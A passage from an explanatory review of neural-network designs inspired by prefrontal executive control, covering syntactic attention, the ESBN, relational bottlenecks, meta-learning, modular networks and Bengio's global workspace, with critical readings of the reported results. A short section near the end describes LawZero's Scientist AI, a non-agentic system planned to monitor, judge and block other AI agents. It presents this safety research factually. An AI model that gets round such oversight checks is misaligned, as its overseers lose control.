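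Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built a network for the add-jump split. The team, which included O'Reilly and Bengio, published the paper a year before "Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex". They took the idea from Broca's area, a part of the PFC that helps people parse sentences and, on one view, directs attention to word meanings stored elsewhere in the brain. Their network likewise has one stream for meaning and another that determines which word to use at each step.

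The meaning stream turns each word xⱼ into a list of numbers, without any information about the rest of the command:

mⱼ = W xⱼ

The syntax stream represents each word by the words around it. One LSTM reads the command from left to right and another reads it from right to left. The syntactic code hⱼ joins the first LSTM's state after reading the words before word j to the second LSTM's state after reading the words that follow it, so hⱼ leaves out word j itself.

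To produce action i, the network compares its current state s with the syntactic code of every word, turns the results into weights, and uses these weights to average the meanings:

αᵢⱼ = softmax(sᵢ₋₁ · hⱼ)
dᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ mⱼ

It chooses the action from dᵢ alone. A second average, Σ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, updates the state s, so the syntax stream also determines the next weights.

Suppose the network has learned to answer "walk twice" by attending to the first word at both steps. In "jump twice", the first word has the same syntactic code, because that code depends only on the word "twice" that follows. If the network again attends to the first word, the meaning stream supplies JUMP, which the network learned from the isolated example. The rule for "twice" therefore doesn't depend on the meaning of "jump".

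Over five training runs, the network averaged 91.1% correct on the add-jump test, with a standard deviation of 10.3. The median was 98.5%, so the two weakest runs averaged only about 79%. The scores may vary partly because the separation isn't complete. The syntactic code of "twice" still depends on the words before it, including "jump", so an unfamiliar verb can disturb the weights.

The comparison with the 12.5% baseline is not controlled, because Russin and colleagues took that figure from Bastings and colleagues' paper. Their own ablations are more informative. When they let the meaning stream use information about neighbouring words, the average fell to 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 32.7. When they instead let the syntax stream influence the choice of action directly, the average was 88.7%. They count both results as support for a strict separation. Keeping word order out of the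 meanings clearly helped, but the second result differs from the full model's by far less than the variation between runs, so keeping syntax away from the output may not have mattered.

Specialised designs of this kind had little testing outside SCAN. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) tried another design on English-to-French translation. The training data contained a new word in only one sentence pattern, "I am daxy", and the test used it in others. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 62.5%, or to 100% if other correct translations counted. These percentages match one, five and eight correct answers out of eight, so the test was probably tiny.

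### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) applied a stricter separation to images. Its Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers z, and an LSTM controller. The two parts interact only through a two-column memory. For each image, the network stores z in one column and a label k, produced by the controller, in the other.

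The network also compares each new image with those already in memory:

wᵢ = softmax(zᵢ · z)
cᵢ = σ(γ(zᵢ · z) + β)
r = g Σ wᵢ [kᵢ, cᵢ]

The weights w are largest for the stored images that best match the new one. The result r contains the weighted average of the stored images' labels and a confidence value c, which measures how good the match was. The variable g is a gate, and γ and β are learned numbers. The controller receives only r, never an image.

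If the images are a cup, a key and a cup, the third matches the first, so the controller gets back the label it wrote for the first. It would get back the same label for a leaf, a boat and a leaf. It can therefore learn the pattern ABA in a form that applies to any objects.

Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN on four tasks with 100 written characters as the objects. In the first, the network had to decide whether two characters were the same. In relational matching, it saw a pair and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relation, such as being identical to each other. In the missing-object task, a row of three characters reappeared in a different order with one left out, and the network had to find the missing one. In the pattern task, the network had to complete a second row to follow the same pattern as the first, which was ABA, ABB or AAA.

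The researchers withheld some characters from training and tested the networks only on those. The table gives the percentage correct in the hardest condition, averaged over ten networks of each type. Training used two characters for the same-or-different task and five for the others.

| Task | Guessing | ESBN | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | ESBN without normalisation | Transformer without normalisation |
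|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 50 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Relational matching | 50 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Missing object | 25 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| Pattern | 25 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 95.2 | 38.6 |

Normalisation is an extra step that rescales the numbers for each image relative to the other images in the same problem. With only two images, this does much of the comparison, because subtracting their average leaves zeros if the images are identical and equal and opposite numbers if they differ. For relational matching, the researchers normalised each pair separately, which also gave every network information about which images belonged together. The ESBN performed at chance on these two tasks without normalisation, so its results on them are weak evidence for the two-column memory. On the other two tasks, it beat the transformer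 by a wide margin with or without normalisation.

Like the ESBN, the Neural Turing Machine has an LSTM controller and an external memory, but its controller receives the images directly. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), which introduced the ESBN, points out that both networks search their memory by content in the same way and concludes that the divided memory probably explains the difference in their results.

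The other networks could learn these rules too, if they had more variety in training. With fifteen characters instead of five, the transformer scored 92.7% on missing objects and 92.0% on patterns. The missing-object task had 10,000 training problems with fifteen characters but only 360 with five, so having fewer problems also contributed to the collapse to 32.1%. The ESBN's main advantage is that it needs much less experience to find the rule. It finished learning within 100 to 200 weight updates, while the others needed thousands or tens of thousands.

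That advantage comes partly from the choice of tasks. All four depend on whether images are the same, and the ESBN has a built-in way to compare images. Its controller can't learn a rule that depends on what an image shows, such as "press the left button for a dog". It also couldn't do the Stroop test without another route from the memory to the answer, because the answer is the colour itself.

### The relational bottleneck

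Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, turned the ESBN's design into a general principle. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes on only the relations between objects and holds back the objects' own features. If the objects are x₁ to x_N, the rest of the network receives only the set

R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)}, for all i ≠ j

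where r is usually a dot product of two encoded objects. If r is 1 for identical objects and 0 for different ones, then comparing the first object with the second, the first with the third and the second with the third gives 0, 1 and 0 for any ABA pattern.

The review also defines when this is safe. A task is relational if R carries as much information about the answer Y as the full input X does:

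I(R; Y) = I(X; Y)

In such a task, the bottleneck discards only irrelevant detail, which leaves fewer wrong solutions for the network to learn. Any other task requires some of the discarded information. The review acknowledges that human reasoning mixes abstract relations with concrete content, and suggests a softer bottleneck that lets some content through.

Two later designs apply the principle without the ESBN's step-by-step memory. CoRelNet compares all the objects at once and passes on only the table of results. The Abstractor changes the attention mechanism of a transformer. It still computes queries and keys from the objects, but it replaces the values with learned lists of numbers S that do not depend on what the objects look like:

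softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) S

Unlike an ordinary transformer, the Abstractor passes on only the pattern of matches between objects, not their content. It learned to put objects in order much faster than either a transformer or an otherwise similar network with standard attention. The second comparison is good evidence that this bottleneck helps, because the two networks differ in little else.

Some of the results also resemble human learning. Children learn to count out one object, then two, then three, and at about five they can suddenly count larger sets. In a simulation, a transformer took about as long to learn each number as the last, while an LSTM took longer with each new one. The ESBN learned slowly up to four and quickly after five, because its controller had learned to stop when the current number matched the target, whatever the target was. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional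 Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a bottleneck can also help a network discover separate dimensions of its input from little data, much as the gate did in Rougier and colleagues' model.

It is less clear that the bottleneck corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. The ESBN's memory resembles episodic memory, and according to the review, the hippocampus might bind labels to objects. However, some patients with hippocampal damage can still reason abstractly, whereas prefrontal damage often severely impairs abstract reasoning. The prefrontal cortex might do the binding, or it might represent the abstract structure that another area binds to objects.

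### Better training for ordinary transformers

A new design can look better than it is if the ordinary network it is compared with was poorly trained. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed how large this effect can be. One of its tests was COGS, in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas and must handle new combinations of words and structures. The published score for a transformer was 35%.

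The original researchers used early stopping, which ends training when the score on a validation set stops improving. Their validation sentences were of the same kind as the training sentences, so the network soon got nearly all of them right, and training ended while its performance on new combinations was still improving. Turning off early stopping in the original code raised the score on new combinations to 65%. Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with a few more changes, such as a fixed learning rate and a different scaling of the numbers that represent words and positions. The original result was also unstable. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced it to 2.5%.

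On PCFG, a benchmark of instructions for copying, reversing and otherwise changing lists, longer training alone raised the score for new combinations from 72% to 87%. Two changes to the architecture then raised it to 96%. The first represents the distance between two words instead of each word's position. The second uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned for one step is available at all the others. Both changes are inductive biases, but neither gives the network a separate controller.

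The gains were uneven. On the hardest splits of CFQ, where models turn questions into database queries, average accuracy rose from 19% to 20%. On SCAN's length split, the improved transformer scored 100% when training included answers of up to 26 actions, but only 20% with the usual limit of 22, which removes some combinations from training entirely. Most of the benchmarks had no validation set for unfamiliar problems, so Csordás and colleagues had to study the effect of their changes on the test data, which may have inflated their results somewhat.

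They did not test the add-jump split, so their results are not direct evidence about syntactic attention. The results are still a reason to distrust any large gain over a baseline from that period, and to rely more on ablations in which one team trains both networks.

### Systematicity from meta-learning

Lake and Baroni, who had introduced SCAN as a challenge to neural networks, later got a transformer to pass most of it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they changed the training data and kept standard transformer components. They used a form of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks and so becomes better at learning new ones.

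Each task gives the network some study examples and a new command. The meanings of words change between tasks, so "jump" might call for WALK in one task and LOOK in another. The network therefore can't rely on a fixed meaning stored in its weights. It has to take the meaning from the study examples and combine it with a grammar that stays the same. In effect, the weights come to hold the rules and the context holds the content, which is the separation that Kriete and colleagues had designed into their network.

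A transformer with ordinary training made errors on 99.27% of the add-jump test, so the split was still hard in 2023. With meta-learning, the same architecture made errors on 0.22%. On two other SCAN splits that test new combinations, errors fell from 51.13% and 100% to less than 0.1%. On the parts of COGS that test new uses of words, errors fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

Lake and Baroni also compared a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters to people. Twenty-five participants studied 14 instructions in an invented language and then carried out ten new ones. For example, if "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "do it three times", then "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time, and the best of the trained transformers did so 82.4% of the time. The transformer also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but its training data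 had deliberately included such mistakes at roughly the human rate.

The results are strong evidence that a network doesn't need a separate controller to apply rules to new words, but they don't show that ordinary training produces this ability. Lake and Baroni designed the changing meanings so that the network had to behave systematically, and to do this they needed to know something about which words are of the same type. For SCAN and COGS, they also made the processing of the study examples more modular so that the network could handle longer sequences. Inductive bias can come from the training data as well as the architecture, and here most of it came from the data.

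The network still got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Changing the meanings of words had given it no practice with longer answers or new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the particular commands are new. The ESBN has a similar restriction, but its limits come from the comparison its designers built in rather than from the choice of training tasks.

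*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) agrees that such results have weakened the old challenge to neural networks. It adds that the philosopher Jerry Fodor, besides predicting that networks would fail, took the systematicity of human thought as evidence that thought has an underlying language-like structure. A network that becomes systematic after special training does not establish how people think systematically.

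### Rules learned in context

Large language models can show a similar ability without training designed for it. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compared two ways for a network to learn. With in-weight learning, the network changes its weights after errors, while with in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the network picks up a new task from examples in its input. Russin had also led the work on syntactic attention.

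In one task, the network had to place coloured animals on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined the column and the animal determined the row, or the other way round. The network saw where nine of the 25 combinations went and had to place the other 16. If it learned where blue things go and where alligators go, it could place a blue alligator without having seen one.

A transformer that learned the task only by changing its weights mastered the nine examples but did poorly on the new combinations. After meta-learning on many related tasks, the same kind of network could place the new combinations with its weights frozen. Two older language models, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, also did well with only the nine examples in the prompt, though they had trained on ordinary text and not on Lake and Baroni's artificial tasks.

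Both language models did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that colour and animal together determined each coordinate. Both also did better when the examples came in an orderly sequence, with one colour or one animal at a time. People benefit from order in this task too, with 47 of 58 participants generalising after an orderly sequence, compared with 36 of 60 after a shuffled one. In the meta-learning experiments, the benefit of order depended on the training data, so it did not require a brain-like architecture.

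These findings weaken the case for building in a separation between rules and content, but one can still argue that the separation lets models learn from less data. Webb, Frankland and colleagues accept that large language models can solve analogy problems as well as college students, but object that the models need far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, while the ESBN can learn some relations from as few as four examples. The comparison is not quite fair, since the ESBN learns only one narrow rule from those examples, while a language model learns almost everything it can do from its training text.

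Russin and colleagues still expect the brain's architecture to matter in people, particularly the gating and step-by-step attention of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. They suggest these mechanisms may also have shaped how people write. If so, a language model could learn some prefrontal-like behavior from human text without having a part that resembles the prefrontal cortex.

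## Bengio's specialised modules and limited shared workspace

The networks in the previous section have one controller, which works on content stored in another part of the network. In Yoshua Bengio's architectures, control comes instead from competition between modules. Each module has its own parameters, exchanges little information with the others, and competes with them for the input or for room in a small shared memory. Bengio began this work in 2017, three years before he and two colleagues called for a prefrontal component in deep learning.

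### Attending to a few variables

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed that a network should base each prediction or decision on only a few elements of what it represents. This constraint is the "prior" of the title, meaning an inductive bias. By consciousness he meant attention to information that a person can report and use, and he set aside the question of subjective experience.

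In this design, an agent turns its observation s into a large internal state h. Attention then picks a few elements of h to form a much smaller state c:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)
cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

F and C are recurrent networks, and z is random noise that lets C make different selections. The state c corresponds to a single thought and holds about as much content as a sentence. Another network, the verifier, checks whether an earlier thought is consistent with the agent's current state.

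Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. Predicting every pixel of the scene is nearly impossible, because the blocks could land in countless ways. It is much easier to predict whether the pile will fall, which depends on only a few facts. If a network has to make useful predictions from a few elements at a time, training should push it to represent such facts separately.

The paper leaves open how attention should learn what to select. Rewarding accurate predictions isn't enough, because the network could always choose something trivially predictable. Bengio suggested that the agent's reward on its task might eventually teach it to choose well. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of executive function, so the proposal leaves much of the control problem unsolved. The paper also contains no experiments.

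Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, developed the idea into a longer list of inductive biases. The one closest to the 2017 paper is that each dependency between high-level variables involves only a few of them. In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole situation x is a product of small factors:

P(x) ∝ f₁(x_S₁) · f₂(x_S₂) · …

Each factor f depends on a small set S of the variables, which greatly reduces the number of values to learn. A complete probability table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 free entries, whereas nine factors that each link two variables have 36 entries in total.

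Goyal and Bengio see evidence for this assumption in language. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things but makes a strong prediction. Three pixels, by contrast, rarely determine a fourth. If knowledge about the world comes in such small pieces, a small working memory can hold everything needed for one step of reasoning.

They also describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", because more data can make up for a weaker bias. They accept that the benefit of these biases may shrink with very large datasets, and recommend testing them where a learner has only a few examples of a new situation. A modular network that learns faster from little data may therefore have no advantage over a language model trained on much of the internet.

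### When one thing changes

Goyal and Bengio also assume that most changes in the world directly affect only a few variables or mechanisms. For example, a locked door changes the best route through a building but not how doors or corridors work. A learner that stores each mechanism separately would have to relearn only the part that changed.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, worked this out for two variables. One of their examples is rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose someone moves from a dry town to a rainy one where people use umbrellas in the same way. With some invented numbers, the probabilities might be:

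| Probability | Dry town | Rainy town |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Umbrella, if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Umbrella, if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, if there is an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Rain, if there is no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A model that follows the causal direction stores the first three numbers, and only one of them changes. A model that works backwards from umbrellas to rain stores the last three, and all of them change. Both describe each town accurately, so data from a single town isn't enough to tell which is better.

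If each variable has N possible values and only the cause changes, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 parameters and the backward model N² − 1, or 9 and 99 when N = 10. Bengio and colleagues compared the two models in 10,000 simulated changes of this kind. The causal model adapted faster, especially over the first 10 to 20 examples, but the backward model eventually caught up.

The benefit depends on what changes. If people started using umbrellas differently, the causal model would have to relearn 90 parameters, only slightly fewer than 99. The learner also needs modules that match the real mechanisms. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the two variables and built both models, but a network that starts from images has to discover suitable modules itself.

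### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a network meant to discover such modules during training. Each module, or RIM, is a small recurrent network with its own state hₖ. At every time step the modules compete to read the input, and the winners update their states and then read from the other modules.

To run the competition, the network adds a row of zeros to the input x, which gives the matrix X. Each module then computes:

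Aₖ = softmax(hₖWₖ(XW₁)ᵀ / √d) XW₂

The W's are learned matrices, and d is the length of a key. This is the attention formula used in transformers, except that the query comes from the module's state and the keys and values come from the input. A module that puts most of its attention on the row of zeros gives little weight to the input. The network activates the modules that put the least attention on the zeros, up to a fixed number. If three modules put 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 of their attention on the zeros and two may be active, the network activates the last two.

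Each active module takes in what it read, and the others keep their state:

h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, Aₖ) if module k is active
hₖ(new) = hₖ if it isn't

The active modules then exchange information by a second round of attention:

hₖ(new) = h̃ₖ + softmax(qₖKᵀ / √d) V

Here qₖ is the module's query, and K and V stack the keys and values of all the modules. An active module can read from an inactive one, so information stored earlier remains available.

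An inactive module works like a closed gate. One decision protects a whole group of units, as with a stripe in PBWM, the gated model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. Dividing the network into modules also reduces the number of connections. Six modules of 100 units have 6 × 100² = 60,000 recurrent weights for each LSTM gate, while an undivided network of the same size has 600² = 360,000.

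Goyal and colleagues call the selection top-down because a module's state influences whether it reads the input. Their network has no part dedicated to holding a goal, so this is weaker than top-down modulation in Miller and Cohen's theory, where a separate goal signal biases the competition. In some reinforcement learning experiments, Goyal and colleagues also fed previous actions, rewards and instructions into the selection, which is closer to a goal signal. They report that this improved Atari scores in preliminary tests.

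### Whether competition improves generalisation

In the simplest test, the network read ten digits, received blank inputs and then had to reproduce the digits. The blank inputs lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in testing. In the second test, the network read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel and had to recognise them at a higher resolution than in training. In the third, the network learned to control a simulated running robot by imitating an expert, and the researchers then disturbed the robot's joints.

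The table gives the results under the changed conditions. The column for all six modules covers the case where the competition excluded none of them.

| Test | LSTM | Transformer | Some of six modules active | All six modules active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after 200 steps (error, lower is better) | 3.56 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Digits at 19 × 19 pixels (% correct) | 52.2 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 56.2 |
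| Disturbed robot (reward) | 2,500 | not tested | 3,800 | 2,700 |

The robot test gives some of the clearest evidence for competition. All the versions scored between 5,300 and 5,500 before the disturbance, so the difference of about 1,100 afterwards between three active modules and six reflects robustness. The margins of error were 200 for three modules and 400 for six.

The gain on digits is less reliable. Training images measured 14 × 14 pixels, and the score of 73.4% comes from a network with four active modules. With five active modules, the score fell to 43.1%, below the LSTM. All the networks scored poorly at 24 × 24 pixels, where the best modular one reached 38.1% and the LSTM 21.9%.

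On the copying task, the modules account for less of the improvement than they appear to in the table. A network with only one module, and so no competition, had an error of 0.2 after the long gap, much closer to the full system's 0.00 than to the LSTM's 3.56. Even a single module can use attention to read its own state, which may explain much of the gain. Competition still seems to have helped, since with nine modules the error was at most 0.01 when three to six were active, but 0.24 when all nine were. Networks whose modules couldn't communicate mostly failed to learn even the 50-step gap, so their poor test scores are little evidence about generalisation.

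Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The balls move independently except when they collide, so the task suits separate modules. After training with four balls, the modular network predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size did not substantially reduce the gap. The evidence that each module learned to handle one ball was weaker. The modules' activity followed the balls' positions early in training, but less closely later. The researchers think the motion had become predictable enough that the network no longer needed to attend to it constantly.

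In the broadest comparison, on 41 Atari games, agents with RIMs scored higher than agents with an LSTM in 35 games, lower in five and the same in one. With RIMs, the score rose from 26,320 to 230,324 in Demon Attack but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in Kangaroo. The researchers used the same training settings for both networks and averaged each score over three runs. An agent without competition for the input did substantially worse than the full version but still beat the LSTM, so competition explains only part of the gain.

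These scores come from the games the agents trained on, so they measure learning more than generalisation. In a preliminary transfer test, the researchers trained agents on one game and then moved them to another. Earlier training helped the modular agents in nine of 12 new games and the LSTM agents in three.

### A workspace for all the modules

The modules in this first design communicate in pairs. Bengio's next step drew on global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed. In this theory, the brain contains many specialists that work in parallel. A few at a time can place information in a workspace of limited size, which makes it available to all the others. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) explains that attention can be seen as the policy for admitting information to the workspace,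 and working memory as the ability to keep it there and use it.

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) uses driving to describe how a shared workspace could override a habit. One specialist module might follow the lane while another detects loud sounds. If a child steps into the road, an alert enters the workspace, and the modules that respond to it take over from the usual driving routine. The alert must be in a form that all the modules can use, whether it came from sight or hearing.

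Their network has a memory M with a few slots. The modules first compete to write to it:

M ← softmax(MW₁(RW₂)ᵀ / √d) RW₃

R stacks the states of all the modules. The queries come from the workspace, so its current contents influence what enters next. In one version every module contributes according to its weight, and in another only the highest-scoring modules write to the workspace. A gate then determines how much of the old content remains.

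In the second step, every module reads from the updated workspace:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ mⱼW₄

Here mⱼ is the content of slot j, and sₖⱼ is module k's attention weight on that slot. Each module then updates as usual. The same method works in a transformer, where each token position replaces a module.

This design is closer to Miller and Cohen's theory than the first. A goal in the workspace could affect every module and influence what the network admits next. But the network has to learn to put a goal there and keep it, and the design doesn't reserve a slot for one.

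The workspace can also require less computation than pairwise communication. If n modules communicate in pairs, the network computes n² attention scores. With m slots, it computes mn scores for writing and mn for reading. For 100 modules and eight slots, this means 1,600 scores instead of 10,000, and the difference grows with the number of modules. With ten modules and the same eight slots, the workspace would require more scores, 160 instead of 100.

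### What the workspace added

Goyal and colleagues used a bouncing-ball task to test the effect of the workspace's size. They added the workspace to SCOFF, a related modular network, and measured how well the network assigned different balls to different modules. A perfect division scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

| Workspace | Division of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise communication) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
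| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace of the right size cut the prediction error by more than half. A ten-slot workspace barely helped, which supports the claim that limited capacity is useful in itself. But a two-slot workspace was worse than none, so a designer has to find a suitable size for each task.

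The workspace also improved the division of labour when a modular transformer learned to generate images of four handwritten digits. Without the workspace, the same module was active for every pixel, whereas adding it led one module to be active mainly for the digits and two others for different parts of the background.

The gain was much smaller on CATER, a set of videos in which a model has to identify where an object ends up, even if another object has covered it. A transformer with a workspace got 71.3% right and an ordinary one 70.8%. Goyal and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the margins of error were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The version in which only five positions could write to the workspace scored 71.1%, so strict competition had no visible advantage over the softer kind.

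For Atari, the researchers trained agents on one of three games and then on one of 12 others. Adding a workspace to the same modules raised the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second, a modest gain over a good baseline. Apart from the change of game, these tests provide little evidence about how the modules handle unfamiliar conditions, which was the main reason for building them.

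### Whether training finds the right modules

These experiments do not show whether the modules do better because each has learned a distinct job. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) therefore created tasks for which they knew in advance how the work should be divided among the modules.

Each example consists of some numbers x and a label c that identifies a rule. In their simplest illustration, the numbers are 1 and 2. If c calls for addition the answer is 3, and if it calls for multiplication the answer is 2. In the experiments, the rules were mostly different weighted sums, such as:

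y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Ideally, each module would learn one rule. The researchers gave the modular networks exactly as many modules as there were rules, and combined the modules' answers using weights p:

ŷ = Σ pₘŷₘ

They compared four kinds of network. The first was monolithic, a single large network that received x and c. The second was an ordinary modular network, in which each module also received x and c and the network learned the weights. The third had to base the weights on c alone, so irrelevant numbers couldn't affect the choice of module. In the fourth, the researchers set the weights themselves and always chose the right module.

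They trained about 20,000 networks with 2 to 32 rules. Some used ordinary layers, some used attention and some were recurrent. They kept the total number of parameters roughly equal within the tests, so the modular networks didn't do better or worse simply because of their size.

The network with correct weights usually did best, both on data like the training data and on larger numbers or longer sequences. It also learned faster. Its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. With only a few, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better.

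The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin. The researchers examined the weights to find out why. In some networks a module was hardly ever active while another handled several rules, a problem they call collapse. One of their measures is:

collapse = 1 − R · min p(m)

R is the number of rules, and p(m) is how often the network uses module m. With four rules, the score is 0 if the network uses each module a quarter of the time and 1 if it never uses one of them.

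Another measure tests how well the modules specialise:

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

I is the mutual information, which here means how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. The score is 0 if each rule has its own module and 1 if the choice of module is unrelated to the rule. Choosing modules at random avoids collapse because all of them get equal use, but it produces no specialisation.

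Training produced more specialisation than random choice but fell far short of the correct division, and the shortfall grew with the number of rules. Basing the weights only on the rule label helped a little. The modular network could represent the correct solution, but training didn't find it.

One possible reason is that the error signal reaching each module is multiplied by that module's weight in the formula for ŷ, so the module learns mainly from examples on which it already has influence. If one module happens to become slightly better at two rules early on, it may gain weight on both and keep improving, while another falls out of use. Mittal and colleagues suggest that extra incentives to share the work among modules, or changes to the training schedule, might help.

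A large enough monolithic network can also represent every solution available to a modular one. The argument for modules is therefore that they make a good solution easier to find, and this study shows that they do so only partly. Monolithic networks may also form modules of their own, as a later section discusses.

The experiments may have understated or overstated the benefits of modularity. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune each network's training settings, and they generated unlimited new examples, although modularity may help most when data is scarce. They also didn't test strict competition, in which only the top few modules are active, so the results don't directly apply to RIMs. However, they gave every network a label for the rule and the right number of modules. Working out which rule applies, as a person must in the Wisconsin card sorting test, is the executive's job, and the researchers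 did it for the best network.

### Mixture of experts in language models

Many large language models already contain modules and a mechanism that chooses between them. The design, called mixture of experts, goes back to work by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues in 1991. In a typical transformer of this kind, some layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token:

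p = softmax(Wx)
y = Σ pₘEₘ(x), for the selected experts only

Here x is the token, and Eₘ(x) is the output of expert m. A layer with 64 experts that uses two for each token runs only 1/32 of its experts' parameters on that token. The main purpose is to give a model more parameters without a matching increase in computation.

The router affects what other parts of the model do, so it has something in common with an executive mechanism. By the later layers, x may also contain information from an instruction earlier in the text, and the task can then influence which experts the router picks. But the router has no memory of its own. It picks experts anew for each token in each layer, so it can't hold a goal through distraction unless the rest of the model carries that goal in the token's representation.

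Developers commonly add a training penalty when the router uses some experts much more than others, because idle experts waste parameters and overloaded ones slow the computer down. An executive mechanism, by contrast, might need to keep the same module active for a long time and leave the others idle. Equal use also doesn't mean that each expert has learned a separate job, as Mittal and colleagues' random baseline shows.

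A mixture of experts also lacks the narrow channel that is central to Bengio's proposal. The experts' outputs go back into the representations of all the tokens, and ordinary self-attention then moves information between tokens, so the experts don't compete to place information in a small workspace. The success of these language models is therefore not evidence for the shared workspace or for the idea that routing provides executive control.

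### Bengio's work since 2023

Bengio has since turned to AI safety. According to his LawZero biography, he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and making it benefit everyone. This led to the founding of the nonprofit research organisation LawZero in 2025. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to other researchers, he writes that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings and could no longer do so once ChatGPT came out. These reasons concern safety, so his move is not evidence that the modular designs failed.

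Bengio's main project is now the Scientist AI, which is meant to understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In the system, a generator produces ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. During training, the system should receive no feedback about the later consequences of its answers, so that it doesn't learn to steer events.

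The estimator loosely resembles the verifier in the 2017 paper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents the Scientist AI as a safer path, also cites the work on causal mechanisms. However, LawZero's summary of the design mentions neither competing modules nor a shared workspace. The aim is also very different from building an artificial prefrontal cortex, because the core of executive function is holding a goal and acting on it, and the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals of its own.

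LawZero does expect the system to oversee AI agents that have goals. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported on a formal safety case for an AI without agency that would watch and judge other models, and block them where necessary. Blocking an action resembles inhibition by the prefrontal cortex, but the check comes from outside the agent and is meant to prevent harm rather than help the agent generalise.

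## LeCun's configurator, world model and short-term memory

Bengio's shared workspace could hold a goal, but the design reserves no part of it for one. Yann LeCun, who wrote the 2021 Turing lecture with Bengio and Hinton, proposed an architecture with a separate module for this purpose. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules, including a configurator responsible for "executive control". It is a position paper with no experiments, and LeCun credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work.

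LeCun starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need enormous numbers of trials. He thinks the difference lies in world models, which predict the results of actions. A learner who already knows how heavy objects move can predict that taking a bend too fast is dangerous without first skidding off the road.

### The six modules

The table lists each module's job, what the configurator can adjust in it, and the part of the brain that LeCun compares it to.

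| Module | Job | What the configurator adjusts | Part of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Which details it extracts | Sensory areas of the cortex |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts future states | Which aspects of the world it simulates | Parts of the PFC |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for how bad it is | The weight of each kind of cost | Reward structures such as the amygdala, and part of the PFC |
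| Actor | Proposes actions and improves them | The reactive behaviour it uses | Premotor cortex |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Not specified | Hippocampus |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | | Parts of the PFC |

The cost module drives the agent's behaviour. It adds up two kinds of cost for a state s:

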